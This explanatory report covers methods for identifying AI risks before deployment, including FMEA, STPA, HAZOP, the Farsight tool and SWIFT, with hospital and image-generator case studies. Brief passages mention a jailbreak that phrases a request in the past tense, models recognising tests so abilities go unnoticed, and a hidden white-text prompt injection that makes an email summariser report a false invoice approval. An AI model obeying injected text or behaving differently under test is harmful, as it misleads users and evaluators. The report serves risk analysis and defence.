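# How the risks of AI systems are identified before harm occurs

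## What it means to identify a risk in advance

Risk identification means finding and describing the ways a system could cause harm, before estimating how likely or serious each harm would be. Engineers do it for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. Companies, regulators and researchers now also do it for AI, especially general-purpose models. These models, which include those behind well-known chatbots, can write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject.

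Identification is one stage of risk management, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led review, divides into five. Suppose a shop that sells household appliances wants a chatbot to answer its customers. During planning, the shop decides what the chatbot is for, who will use it and how much harm to tolerate. During identification, its staff list what could go wrong, usually in a document called a risk register. During analysis, they work out how likely and how severe each risk is, and during evaluation they compare the results with the limit set during planning. During mitigation, they act to bring the risks below that limit. They then repeat the process, because mitigation can create new risks.

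If a risk is missing from the list, nobody later estimates its size, compares it with a limit or builds a protection against it.

### The vocabulary

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) vocabulary for this work, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged, defines risk very broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which may be good or bad. Safety engineers use the word more narrowly, as does *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), which follows the EU's AI Act and defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In that narrower sense, the terms apply to the shop's chatbot as follows.

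| Term | Meaning | In the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Anything that, alone or with other things, can give rise to a risk | The shop's instructions to the model cover returns and deliveries but not product safety |
| Hazard | A property or state of a system that can lead to harm | The model produces equally fluent answers whether they are true or false |
| Event | An occurrence, or a change in circumstances | A customer asks about drying towels on an electric heater, and the chatbot approves |
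| Consequence | What follows from the event | A fire in the customer's home |
| Risk | A possible harm, described by how likely and how severe it is | A house fire after wrong advice: improbable on any one day, very serious if it happens |
| Safeguard | Any measure that reduces a risk, whether a person, a procedure or a technical device | A filter that passes safety questions to an employee |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once safeguards are in place | The filter looks for the word "safe", and the customer never uses it |

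Writers disagree about how to distinguish a hazard from a risk source. Ziosi and colleagues reserve "hazard" for things that are harmful by nature, such as high voltage or a pathogen, and treat poor data or unclear responsibilities as other kinds of risk source. Gipiškis and colleagues treat the two terms as near synonyms. This distinction matters less than two notes in the ISO vocabulary. According to one, a control (the standards' word for a safeguard) does not always have the effect people assume. According to the other, residual risk can include risks nobody has identified. The shop's residual risk therefore includes anything its staff never thought of, as well as the few questions that get past the filter, though the shop may count only those questions.

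No procedure can guarantee that every risk is identified in advance. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that safety engineering assumes people can make mistakes at every step, so nobody can be certain that a list of risks is complete. They offer their own catalogue of risk sources as a checklist to make oversights less likely, and warn readers not to treat it as exhaustive.

### Forward, backward, and four questions

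An analyst can trace the chain from hazard to harm in either direction. To reason forward, the shop's staff start with the system. They know that the chatbot states falsehoods fluently, so they consider what could happen when a customer asks about a refund, a heater, or a toy for a baby. This can reveal harms that nobody had in mind, along with many trivial ones. To reason backward, the staff start with the harm. They suppose that a house has burned down after a chat and repeatedly ask why. They might conclude that the chatbot's answer was wrong, and that the question never reached an employee because the filter checked for only a single word, which was chosen by someone who had not read any real customer messages. This method keeps attention on harms that matter, but someone must already have thought of the harm.

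Some techniques work both backward and forward. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a process step by step and lists the ways each step can go wrong, called failure modes. Ziosi and colleagues group FMEA with the backward techniques. *Risk-Based Fault Detection Using Bayesian Networks* describes it as a "bottom–up" procedure, which begins with failures of the smallest parts and traces their effects upward. Both descriptions are fair, because the team asks what could cause each failure mode and what would follow from it.

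People who look for AI risks in advance try to answer four questions. The first is how people will use and misuse the system. This includes foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that ordinary knowledge of human behaviour would lead one to expect. For example, some customers will certainly try to talk a shop's chatbot into a refund they are not due. If the misuser is a determined attacker, analysts write a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, with what means and by what steps. The second question is how the system can fail when everyone uses it as intended. The third is whether the safeguards will hold once they depend on real customers and tired employees. The fourth is what new risks may arise that nobody has listed yet. Customers may soon send their own AI systems to haggle with the shop's, and the staff could not foresee this from past complaints.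 Analysts look for such risks through horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of new threats.

### Why general-purpose AI is hard for the older methods

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a standard technique in industry, is hard to apply to a chatbot. Analysts apply a fixed list of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "less", to each quantity that describes a plant, such as the flow through a pipe. They then ask what could cause each deviation and what it would do. The technique works because a pipe has an intended flow and the plant has a finite number of pipes. For a chatbot, it is hard to say which quantities to list or what "more" would refer to. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that such methods were developed around "bounded, deterministic systems" and are harder to apply to complex, general-purpose ones.

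Risks are hard to identify in advance partly because the uses of AI systems are open-ended. The shop's chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, so unless something prevents it, it can also draft a legal letter or discuss a customer's medication. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, conclude that this variety makes it very difficult to design tests for every way a system could fail. In one of their examples, researchers got past a model's training to refuse harmful requests simply by putting the request in the past tense.

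Developers discover much of what a model can do only after they have trained it. Training may reward only predicting the next word of a text, and Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always foresee which behaviours will emerge. The uncertainty is greatest for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers therefore rely on pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's abilities or behaviour before it is released or used, and on red teaming, in which people or automated systems act as adversaries and try to make the model misbehave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes red teaming as a pillar of AI risk assessment, and as particularly hard where several AI systems interact.

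Tests before release have known gaps. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. They also report that models are distinguishing tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

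There are also few AI accidents to learn from. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can work to such a figure because they have long operating experience with the parts and safeguards. Public databases record AI incidents, but many depend on voluntary reports, so they tend to collect incidents that attracted attention, which are not necessarily the most probable or severe. Many AI safeguards are too new to have any operating record.

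AI systems also change quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person half an hour. A year earlier the figure had been under ten minutes, and the half-hour figure is now well out of date. A risk register written at the start of such a year describes a different system from the one in use at the end.

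### What developers look for, and what they could use

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), companies and research institutes have mostly settled on identifying AI risks with threat models and risk taxonomies, which are organised lists of kinds of risk. The threat models that major developers share concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

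All three start from what a model can do, and Ziosi and colleagues see a weakness in this. They find that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and on propensities, such as a tendency to undermine safeguards, but address deployment context and affordances (what a particular set-up allows the model to do) less systematically. For example, the shop's chatbot can give away money if it has access to the payment system, but can only promise money if it doesn't. A test of the model alone would give the same result in both cases.

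The finding comes from a reading of published frameworks, with Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 documents as the main examples, and the reviewers give no count. Interviews with practitioners are consistent with it. The red teamers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) often left out context when they designed attacks, and chose test data for its size, availability or popularity in the field. Only three had developed techniques for conversations of several turns, which is how most customers would talk to a chatbot.

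Ziosi and colleagues list five open problems in identifying risks and sort them by type. Three arise because frontier AI fits badly with established risk management: interactions that existing techniques capture poorly, events without precedent, and harms that appear only after others have built the model into their products. The fourth, how to describe the effectiveness of safeguards that have hardly been used, lacks a scientific consensus. They treat the fifth, the neglect of context, as a shortcoming in implementation that persists mainly because organisations do not apply what they already broadly agree on.

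In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) asked which techniques AI developers could borrow from other industries. They started with an international standard on risk assessment and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, collecting more than a hundred in total. Because they were concerned with catastrophes that could kill millions of people, they excluded techniques that deal only with business risks, neglect rare but extreme events, keep people reliable at routine tasks, or were designed for hardware. They preferred techniques that can handle interacting causes, combine different people's views and give insight into future developments.

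Koessler and Schuett selected three techniques for identifying risks. In scenario analysis, a group picks a few driving forces, such as the number of competing companies and the approach of regulators, combines them into several possible futures, and examines each future for risks. They chose scenario analysis because it uses forward reasoning and deals with what has not happened yet. The fishbone method, which is quick and simple, uses backward reasoning. The group draws the harm as the head of a fish and categories of causes as its bones, then keeps asking "why?" along each bone. Risk typologies and taxonomies expose gaps in a list of risks and provide categories for the other two techniques.

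Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that there is little evidence that the futures people construct in scenario analysis come about, and that a fishbone diagram cannot represent feedback, such as a race in which each company cuts corners because the others do. Taxonomies take a lot of work (one from Google DeepMind had 23 authors) and will still miss things, so they say a company should keep at least two. More generally, they advise using several techniques together. This is sensible, but it rests on argument and on experience in other industries; they did not try the techniques on an AI system and count what each one found.

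### How to judge a method that looks ahead

Each of the ten cases below shows one method applied to a real system, rule or exercise. Each has a public record detailed enough to show the steps, and in several cases the findings can be compared with later events. Choosing cases this way favours organisations that publish, so the cases can show how a method works and where it fails, but not how often developers in general identify risks correctly.

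Four tests apply to all methods of identifying risks: coverage, agreement between analysts, comparison with later events, and whether anyone acted on the result. Hospitals have gone further than AI developers in running such tests. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examined two teams in an English hospital trust that had used FMEA on the prescribing, giving and monitoring of two antibiotics. It compared the failures the teams had listed with 22 incidents from the trust's own database. Thirteen were of a kind that the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

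The study used only twenty-two incidents, and staff do not report everything. The dates weaken the case for the method more, however. The incidents ran from 2006 to January 2009 and the teams met in 2009, so the study measured how well the teams covered past failures, and the one they missed was already on file in the same trust. Shebl and colleagues concluded that such teams probably need sources of information beyond their own experience.

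Agreement between analysts is easier to measure than accuracy. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre separately scored 34 failure modes on ten-point scales. For 17 of them, the scores for severity, frequency or ease of detection differed by more than five points. Vague wording may explain much of that spread. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* reports that scores from physicists at several institutions moved closer together after they rewrote their failure modes as concrete scenarios. But analysts can agree and still be wrong, as the two antibiotic teams were when they both overlooked omitted doses.

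Warnings are hard to test against later events. If a developer heeds a warning and removes the hazard, the harm never happens and the warning looks mistaken. A vague enough warning will match almost any outcome. Comparing a warning with later events is most informative when the analysts wrote down beforehand what they expected, in which system and by what path, and when the developer's actions in the meantime are known.

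Koessler and Schuett say that assessing risks may be easier and cheaper than acting on the results, and they urge companies to set up procedures that tie the results to decisions. Without such a procedure, the shop can enter the heater question in its risk register and still launch the chatbot without a filter.

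## Safety engineering applied to an image generator

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s, at first on military equipment. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson and her colleague John Thomas later developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for systems in which software, machines and people direct one another. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues at Google Research and McGill University applied both methods, unaltered, to a text-to-image product, which turns a written description into a picture. They wanted to know whether methods designed to prevent crashes and explosions would also reveal social and ethical risks.

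A text-to-image model is hard to divide into parts that an analyst could examine one by one, so Rismani and colleagues studied what surrounds the model at three stages. During data processing, developers select the training pictures and captions. During integration, they combine the trained model with filters to make a product. For the third stage, use, the analysts imagined a filmmaker who generates pictures for a storyboard and shows it to a client.

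Safety engineers usually do this work inside the company that builds the system, alongside its experts. Rismani and colleagues first had to collect the experts' knowledge. They held three 90-minute workshops with 15 artists from six countries, interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated text-to-image models, and read public documents. The lead author then spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, 60 to 72 hours in total, and three co-authors commented on the drafts. Four members of the group had used the methods in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience of safety engineering. The group presents the results as an illustration of the methods rather than a complete analysis of any product.

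### Failure mode and effects analysis

Rismani and colleagues took the steps for their FMEA of data processing from the public description of a dataset used for Parti, a Google text-to-image model. The dataset's six filters remove records that contain sensitive data, text that is not in English, sexual images, text associated with sexual images, captions that match their pictures poorly, and captions that consist mostly of numbers.

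The analyst then lists the failure modes of each step. A filter might not work at all, work only in part, remove too much, or do something that nobody intended. For each failure mode, the analyst answers three questions and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10:

- What would the effect be, and how severe?
- What would cause the failure, and how often is that likely to occur?
- How would anyone notice, and how likely is it that they would miss it?

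The third score, for detection, runs the opposite way from what its name suggests. A score of 1 means that staff will almost certainly notice the failure, and 10 means that they almost certainly won't. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000. The team proposes corrective actions and usually starts with the failure modes that have the highest numbers. These are the study's own scores for the filter that removes sensitive data:

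| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody filters the data | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| The filter misses some sensitive data | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| The filter also removes harmless data | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |

The filter that misses some data ranks first by a wide margin. Its threshold is easy to set wrongly, and the developers might not notice until the finished model starts reproducing private information. A missing filter has slightly worse effects, but the developers would probably catch it because they check before training that the data has been filtered.

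Rismani and colleagues found 22 failure modes in data processing. Ten mainly affected the quality of the pictures, and 12 had clear social or ethical implications. If a filter lets sexual images into the training data, for example, people may use the model to make sexual images of others without their consent. Researchers and journalists had already described many of these problems.

Rismani and colleagues identified one failure mode that, as far as they knew, no publication had discussed. The filter that removes other languages may also remove recent English words, or words that only some social groups use, because it may not recognise them. Removing these words limits what the model can draw in response to them. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the product could serve artists from those groups worse than others. Rismani and colleagues did not run a filter on real captions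 to see how many such words it removes, so the finding remains a hypothesis. A developer could test it with little effort using a list of recent slang.

### System-theoretic process analysis

In STPA, the analyst starts with the losses people could suffer and works back to the decisions that could cause them, which is the opposite direction to FMEA.

The first step is to list the losses, which can be deaths, injuries or the loss of anything else that the people concerned value. Rismani and colleagues used the workshops and interviews to draw up six: loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. They then listed the hazards that could lead to these losses, including three in data processing. The training data might contain poor pairs of pictures and captions, include harmful content, or represent too narrow a range of people and cultures.

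Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom. Each controller, which may be a person, a team or a machine, sends instructions (called "control actions" in STPA) to the level below and receives feedback from it. In the data-processing diagram, a "responsible ML" team, which handles the ethical and legal side of machine learning, sets requirements for the data. A product team designs filters to meet those requirements and chooses the filters' thresholds. The software that does the filtering sits below both teams.

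The analyst then asks how each control action could cause a hazard. There are four ways, and Rismani and colleagues found examples of all of them across the three stages.

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The client gives the filmmaker no clear requirements |
| Someone takes it, and it causes a hazard | The product team designs a language filter that removes a large share of the data |
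| Someone takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The responsible ML team sends its filtering requirements too late |
| Someone continues it too long or stops too soon | The filmmaker gives up after the first few prompts produce poor pictures |

The late filtering requirements show how the rest of the method works. If the product team gets the requirements when it has nearly finished preparing the data, it can't build the necessary filters in time. Rismani and colleagues linked this delay to all three hazards. One of them, harmful content in the training data, leads to loss of accessibility, quality and reputation.

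Finally, the analyst asks why the requirements would be late. Each answer is a loss scenario, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives several. The responsible ML team may have too many products to review at once. The product team may have waited too long to explain what the product was for and who would use it. The company may have no policy on which requirements apply, so the reviewers have to improvise. In the meantime, the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters.

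The scenarios require different remedies. More reviewers would help in the first case but not in the second, where the reviewers are waiting for information. The analyst turns the scenarios into safety requirements, which are constraints on how the system may operate. A company could forbid its product team from starting training before the filtering requirements arrive. This would prevent the hazard whatever caused the delay, but it would also delay the launch.

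### What each method found

Rismani and colleagues found 22 failure modes and 22 unsafe control actions in data processing. The next stage, integration, involved at least three models: one that screens the user's prompt, one that generates the pictures, and one that screens them. Here they found 14 failure modes and 16 unsafe control actions. One failure mode was a prompt filter that works for English but misses Arabic words written in Latin letters. For the filmmaker's use of the product, they found 11 failure modes and nine unsafe control actions, bringing the total to 47 of each.

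The two lists differed more in content than in length. The analysts found the problem with new English words using both methods, but they found the late requirements and a gap in the feedback between teams at the integration stage only with STPA. At that stage, the product team adjusted the image model without seeing the results from the filters that the responsible ML team had designed, so it could keep making changes without learning how often the filters had to block a picture. Testing the finished model would not reveal such problems, and Rismani and colleagues point out that publications rarely discuss them, partly because companies treat their internal procedures as confidential.

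This is good evidence that STPA draws attention to relations between teams, but weaker evidence that FMEA cannot. The analysts applied FMEA to a list of filters, so they looked for ways filters fail. If they had added "the product team receives the requirements" as a step, they would probably have asked what happens when the requirements are late. The same person also led both analyses, so what she learned from one could have influenced the other.

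Evidence from radiotherapy suggests that FMEA and STPA complement each other. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies, of which three quarters used FMEA and a tenth used STPA. It concludes that the methods concern different aspects of risk and can lead analysts to different causes and remedies. In one study, a team applied both to the same kind of treatment. It listed 132 failure modes using FMEA, and 83 unsafe control actions with 472 possible causes using STPA. A longer list takes more time to review and is not necessarily better.

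The HAZOP guidewords, such as "no" and "more", work like the prompts in both methods. An analyst who asks what happens if a filter removes nothing, or removes too much, is close to using HAZOP. The guidewords suit a filter because it has an intended output, as a pipe does. STPA's four questions apply to instructions instead of measurable quantities, so they are easier to apply to a message from one team to another.

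### When two teams analyse the same process

Rismani and colleagues checked their findings against published work. They acknowledge that full validation is difficult because most of the failures they were trying to predict had not happened yet. A "new" problem in their study is therefore one they had not seen described before, and it may not occur in practice.

Hospitals have tested FMEA more rigorously. The two English teams that overlooked omitted doses had worked separately on the same two antibiotics. Each team identified about 50 failure modes, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

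The scores differed even more. One team's priority numbers added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518, according to Westgard (2012), *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, a critical summary published by a company that sells quality-control tools to laboratories. The teams did not agree on the five most important failures. They made 26 and 39 recommendations, of which nine were the same. Some of the disagreement may be justified, since the members came from two hospitals whose habits may have differed. But a manager with money for five improvements would have spent it differently depending on which team had met.

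The scores also matched the hospital's records poorly. Shebl and colleagues found that the teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams also rated the failures as more severe. Shebl and colleagues suggest that a team asked to imagine a failure may imagine its worst effects, whereas a person who reports an incident knows what happened to the patient. However, in one hospital study they cite, voluntary reports covered only 1% of prescribing errors, so the teams may have been right about frequency.

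One person led all six analyses in the image-generator study, so it did not compare different analysts' results. If AI developers disagree as much as the hospital teams did, a second analyst would have left out many of the failure modes the first listed and added many others. The second analyst might have left out the finding about English words.

### Why the multiplication is unsound

Even if two teams agreed on every score, the RPN would still be mathematically flawed, because it multiplies scores from ordinal scales, which rank things without measuring the distance between them. Multiplication treats a severity of 10 as 1.25 times as bad as a severity of 8, when the scale establishes only that it is worse.

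In the image-generator study, the ranking by risk priority number (RPN) depends partly on numerical labels that someone chose for convenience. The missing filter, which left the training set full of private data, scored 10 × 4 × 2 = 80. The filter that was too strict, which left the training set too small, scored 8 × 7 × 2 = 112, so a team that works strictly by RPN would deal with it first. If the top severity category were labelled 20 instead of 10, the order of the categories and the facts about the filters would stay the same, but the missing filter would score 20 × 4 × 2 = 160 and move ahead of the strict one.

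Shebl and colleagues describe further difficulties, drawing on earlier work by the engineer John Bowles. Multiplying three scores between 1 and 10 can produce only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900, so two RPNs can differ greatly because of a single point on one scale. Very different failures can also receive the same number. A mild failure that happens often (3 × 8 × 8) and a severe one that happens rarely (8 × 3 × 8) both score 192. If the team raises each severity score by one point, the mild failure rises to 256 and the severe one only to 216.

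The choice of cut-off adds to the problem. In the radiotherapy studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed, the most common threshold for a high risk was an RPN above 100. That rule would class the strict filter in the image-generator study as a high risk, but not the missing filter. Sixteen of the studies also set a threshold for severity alone, often at 7 or 8. This simple fix would put the missing filter back on the list of high risks whatever its RPN, but it would not change the order of the other risks.

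Hindmarsh and colleagues also warn against comparing RPNs between hospitals, because each hospital has its own scales and procedures. The same would apply to AI companies. If one developer reported a highest RPN of 150 and another reported 300, a regulator could not conclude that the first had the safer product.

### The case for using the methods anyway

People who use FMEA know that the scores are subjective, and they have ways to reduce the problems this causes. *Enhancing patient care quality and safety under the hospital-wide “One Bed” model*, for example, reports training the team members, standardising the criteria and having members score anonymously. It also recommends adding data from incident reports.

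A stronger defence is that experts will make these judgements in any case, and a written analysis lets other people check them. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon make a similar argument for STPA. They say that no method can force an analyst to think of every harm, but that requiring the analyst to list the losses first lets others see what is missing and object. Staff at the British radiotherapy centre, whose separate scores differed so widely, could see from those scores where they disagreed. According to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, they then met, discussed the differences, removed two of the 34 failure modes and added four. Similarly, anyone who reads the image-generator table can see that a missing filter ranks below a strict one, and can ask whether that is sensible.

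This defence is convincing for the list but much less so for the number. A reader can dispute a failure mode by describing how the system works, but it is hard to say what would show that a detection score should be 5 rather than 6. Shebl and colleagues similarly think it is valuable for people from different professions to map a process and discuss what could go wrong, but see no need to turn potential failures into numbers. They also worry that a team focused on reducing a number may forget about the patients. The defence also assumes that somebody outside the team actually checks the analysis, and organisations may not have time for this.

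Westgard quotes an estimate that an average FMEA in healthcare takes 96 hours of staff time, based on eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes FMEAs that took less time in the children's department of a Finnish university hospital, where teams of three to six people met once or twice. The teams examined eight processes, from brain-injury care to the pasteurisation of breast milk, found 59 failure modes and planned 52 corrective actions. One team decided to replace a type of glass bottle, which it expected to help with four of the five failure modes it had found.

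Färlin-Helin and colleagues conclude that the method suits such a department. But the participants had time to examine only 12 of the 19 topics that staff had proposed. The researchers also note that studies of FMEA usually recommend corrective actions but seldom report that failures became less frequent afterwards. Evidence of such a reduction would matter most to an AI developer deciding whether to adopt the method.

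In the radiotherapy studies, Hindmarsh and colleagues found that teams most often recommended new procedures and extra checks, and very rarely redesigned a process to remove the source of a failure. Most of the recommendations added to the department's work. An AI company could easily make the same mistake. If its filtering requirements are late because the reviewers have too much to do, adding another review will delay them further.

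### Adapting STPA to AI

Rismani and colleagues used STPA without modifying it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon later adapted it in a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), which they first published in 2024 and have since revised. They developed it from the image generator case and two medical projects. One was a statistical model at a Dutch hospital that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. The other was a Canadian project in which a system learns by trial and error how much insulin to give each patient with diabetes.

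PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA. In the first step, the analyst considers three groups of losses: deaths and other physical harm, poor performance, and social harms such as loss of privacy. The guideline suggests four to six losses, and no more than ten, to keep the rest of the analysis manageable. It also recommends drawing the system boundary around the work of developing or using a model rather than the model itself, because developers choose the data and the design but have little direct control over what the model learns from them.

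In the second step, the analyst accounts for components whose roles can change. When doctors are free to ignore the sepsis model's alarm, the model only informs them, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the same software in effect directs them and belongs above them in the diagram.

The third step needed few changes. Most of the unsafe control actions in the three cases came from malfunctions, poor design, misuse or bad coordination between people. In the fourth step, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon added a kind of loss scenario that earlier users of STPA seldom had to consider, in which a system's abilities change after the analysis. A company may retrain the model, update it or offer it to new users without changing its safeguards and procedures. The analyst therefore has to return to the diagram whenever the system changes.

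In the sepsis case, an analysis of this kind can reveal problems that a test of the model alone might miss. The test might show that the alarm is accurate enough, but a doctor who trusts it too much or misunderstands it could still make the wrong diagnosis. Someone who studies the data, the model and the doctor together can trace that error to its possible sources. The data may have lacked certain cases, the developers may have trained the model badly, or nobody may have explained the alarm to the doctor.

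Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that a diagram of instructions and feedback captures informal influence and joint decisions poorly. They also acknowledge that analysts decide what to put in it, so a careless one can leave out the people and keep only the software. To address this, they propose that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists. Judging by the antibiotic teams, those lists may differ a great deal, which would be a reason to combine them rather than pick one.

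The evidence for PHASE is still limited. Its developers checked their hazards against the literature and with experts, and tried the guideline with graduate students and in workshops. They did not compare its results with later incidents, or with what a second group would have found. None of the three cases involved an AI agent. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon expect that the diagrams would help with agents by showing where people lack adequate control. An agent would be a demanding test because the analyst would have to list its actions in advance, even though the agent chooses many of them itself.

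## Asking developers what could go wrong, category by category

The analyst who led the image-generator study spent at least 60 hours on it. Few people who build AI applications have that much time for safety analysis, and many can build the application itself in an afternoon. They write a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language, and a general-purpose model follows it. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that suggests possible harms to these people while they work.

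Farsight's designers interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts. The six who lacked expertise in responsible AI did not usually think about harm while writing them. One, a software engineer, said it was hard to picture harms without knowing how people would use a tool. Farsight therefore suggests possible uses before it suggests harms.

### How Farsight works

Farsight adds a small warning symbol to the window in which a developer writes a prompt. Each time the developer runs the prompt, Farsight turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms. The more reports resemble the prompt, the more noticeable the symbol becomes. An application with a dangerous but unprecedented use may not trigger a warning, because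 Farsight checks only for resemblance to past incidents.

Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with the most similar news reports. Below them, a language model suggests ways people might use the application and one possible harm from each. It sorts these into intended uses, high-stakes uses (in medicine, finance or law, for example) and misuse.

The developer can open a tree diagram from the sidebar. The application is at the root, and clicking it makes the language model add possible uses. Clicking a use adds stakeholders, the people it could affect, and clicking a stakeholder adds harms. The developer can correct, delete or add entries and rate how severe each harm would be.

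For an application that detects toxic messages, Farsight sometimes suggested that HR departments might use it to screen job applicants and unfairly reject some. One person who saw this added that the application would probably misjudge applicants from under-represented groups more often, so it could also undermine a company's efforts to hire a more diverse workforce.

Other suggestions were odd. One of Farsight's suggestions for a maths tutor was that scammers might use it to explain investment schemes to their victims, which some people found interesting and others unrealistic. The suggestions came from PaLM 2, an outdated Google model from 2023, so a current model might produce better ones.

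### What the user study measured

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers, whom they randomly split into three groups of 14. One group used Farsight, and another used Farsight Lite, which leaves out the tree diagram. The third used a written guide that combined Microsoft's procedure for thinking about harms with a published taxonomy of 20 kinds of harm.

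Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms an email summariser could cause, without help. They then used their assigned aid for up to 25 minutes to list harms from the toxic-message detector. Finally, they spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an article summariser, again without help. The two summarisers are similar, so the difference between the first and last lists indicates what people learned from the aid.

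| Aid | Average change in the number of harms people named unaided |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

Practice alone can't explain the increases, because the people with the written guide had the same practice. But tiredness may explain part of the difference, since three people named fewer harms after using the guide, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it had worn them out. The tree diagram did not raise the count further, although people who had used it were more likely to consider indirect stakeholders and harms that lead to other harms.

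The study also found that before using an aid, most people began with how the summariser could malfunction, much as a team does in FMEA. After using one, more of them began with who would use the summariser and for what.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the aids increased the number of harms participants listed but did not change their quality. Seven people with experience of responsible AI rated the harms for likelihood and severity, with three raters for each harm, and none of the aids changed the average ratings significantly. But the raters hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one participant wrote that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and the three raters scored its likelihood as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. With ratings this inconsistent,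 the study could easily have missed a change in quality in either direction.

The study also tested people within minutes of using Farsight, so it can't show how long the effect lasts. Some participants found the experience discouraging because Farsight showed them harms without suggesting what to do about them.

### The structured what-if technique

Long before language models existed, safety engineers in the chemical industry developed the structured what-if technique (SWIFT) as a quicker alternative to the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A facilitator brings together people who know different parts of a system and prepares a list of categories. The group discusses past incidents and existing safeguards, then takes the categories one at a time and asks questions that begin "What if…?" or "How could…?". For each plausible answer, it records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards.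 If those safeguards are too weak, someone in the group takes responsibility for improving them.

Suppose a letting agency, which manages rented flats, wants a tool that summarises its tenants' emails. The group might consist of the employee who answers the emails, the repairs manager, a software developer and a tenant. These are some of the questions they could ask:

| Category | Question | What could happen |
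|---|---|---|
| System failures and limitations | What if the urgent part of an email comes last? | A tenant complains about parking for four paragraphs, then mentions a smell of gas. The summary covers only the parking. |
| Misinformation | What if the summary contains something the tenant never wrote? | A tenant acknowledges a letter about a rent increase, and the summary reports that she has agreed to pay it. |
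| Discrimination and toxicity | What if a tenant writes in poor English, or mixes two languages? | The summaries of his emails are vaguer than those of his neighbours' emails, and his repairs take longer. |
| Privacy and security | What if an email contains medical details? | The tool copies a tenant's diagnosis into a log that every contractor can read. |
| Malicious use | What if the sender writes instructions to the tool? | A line of white text on a white background makes the summary report that a manager has approved a false invoice. |
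| Overreliance | What if staff stop opening the original emails? | Nobody notices the mistakes in the other five rows. |

When the group discusses the smell of gas, the repairs manager points out that staff can always open the original email. The employee who answers the emails replies that she gets 90 a day and would open only the ones whose summaries looked urgent. So this safeguard is weakest when the summary leaves out the danger. The group decides that the tool should show the full text of any email that contains "gas", "smoke" or "leak", and the developer agrees to build this. The residual risk includes emails that describe a gas leak without using any of these words, such as one that says only that the kitchen smells funny.

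Farsight could not supply information like the employee's reply, because no news report or language model contains it. SWIFT relies on the people in the room to find possible answers, while Farsight suggests them to a single user.

SWIFT is quick because the group examines a system as a whole or in large parts. For the same reason, the group can miss a fault in a single component that FMEA would reveal. SWIFT also depends heavily on the facilitator's categories.

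### Where the categories come from

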